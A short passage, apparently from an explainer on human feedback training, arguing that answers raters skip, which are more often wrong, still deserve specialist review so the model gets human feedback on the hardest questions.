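Someone still has to judge the skipped answers. In the example, 4 of the 20 are wrong, twice the model's usual error rate, so checking them would be a good use of specialists' expensive time. If the company discards them, the model gets no human feedback on the questions people find hardest to judge, and its behaviour on those questions will depend on what the reward model has learned from easier ones.
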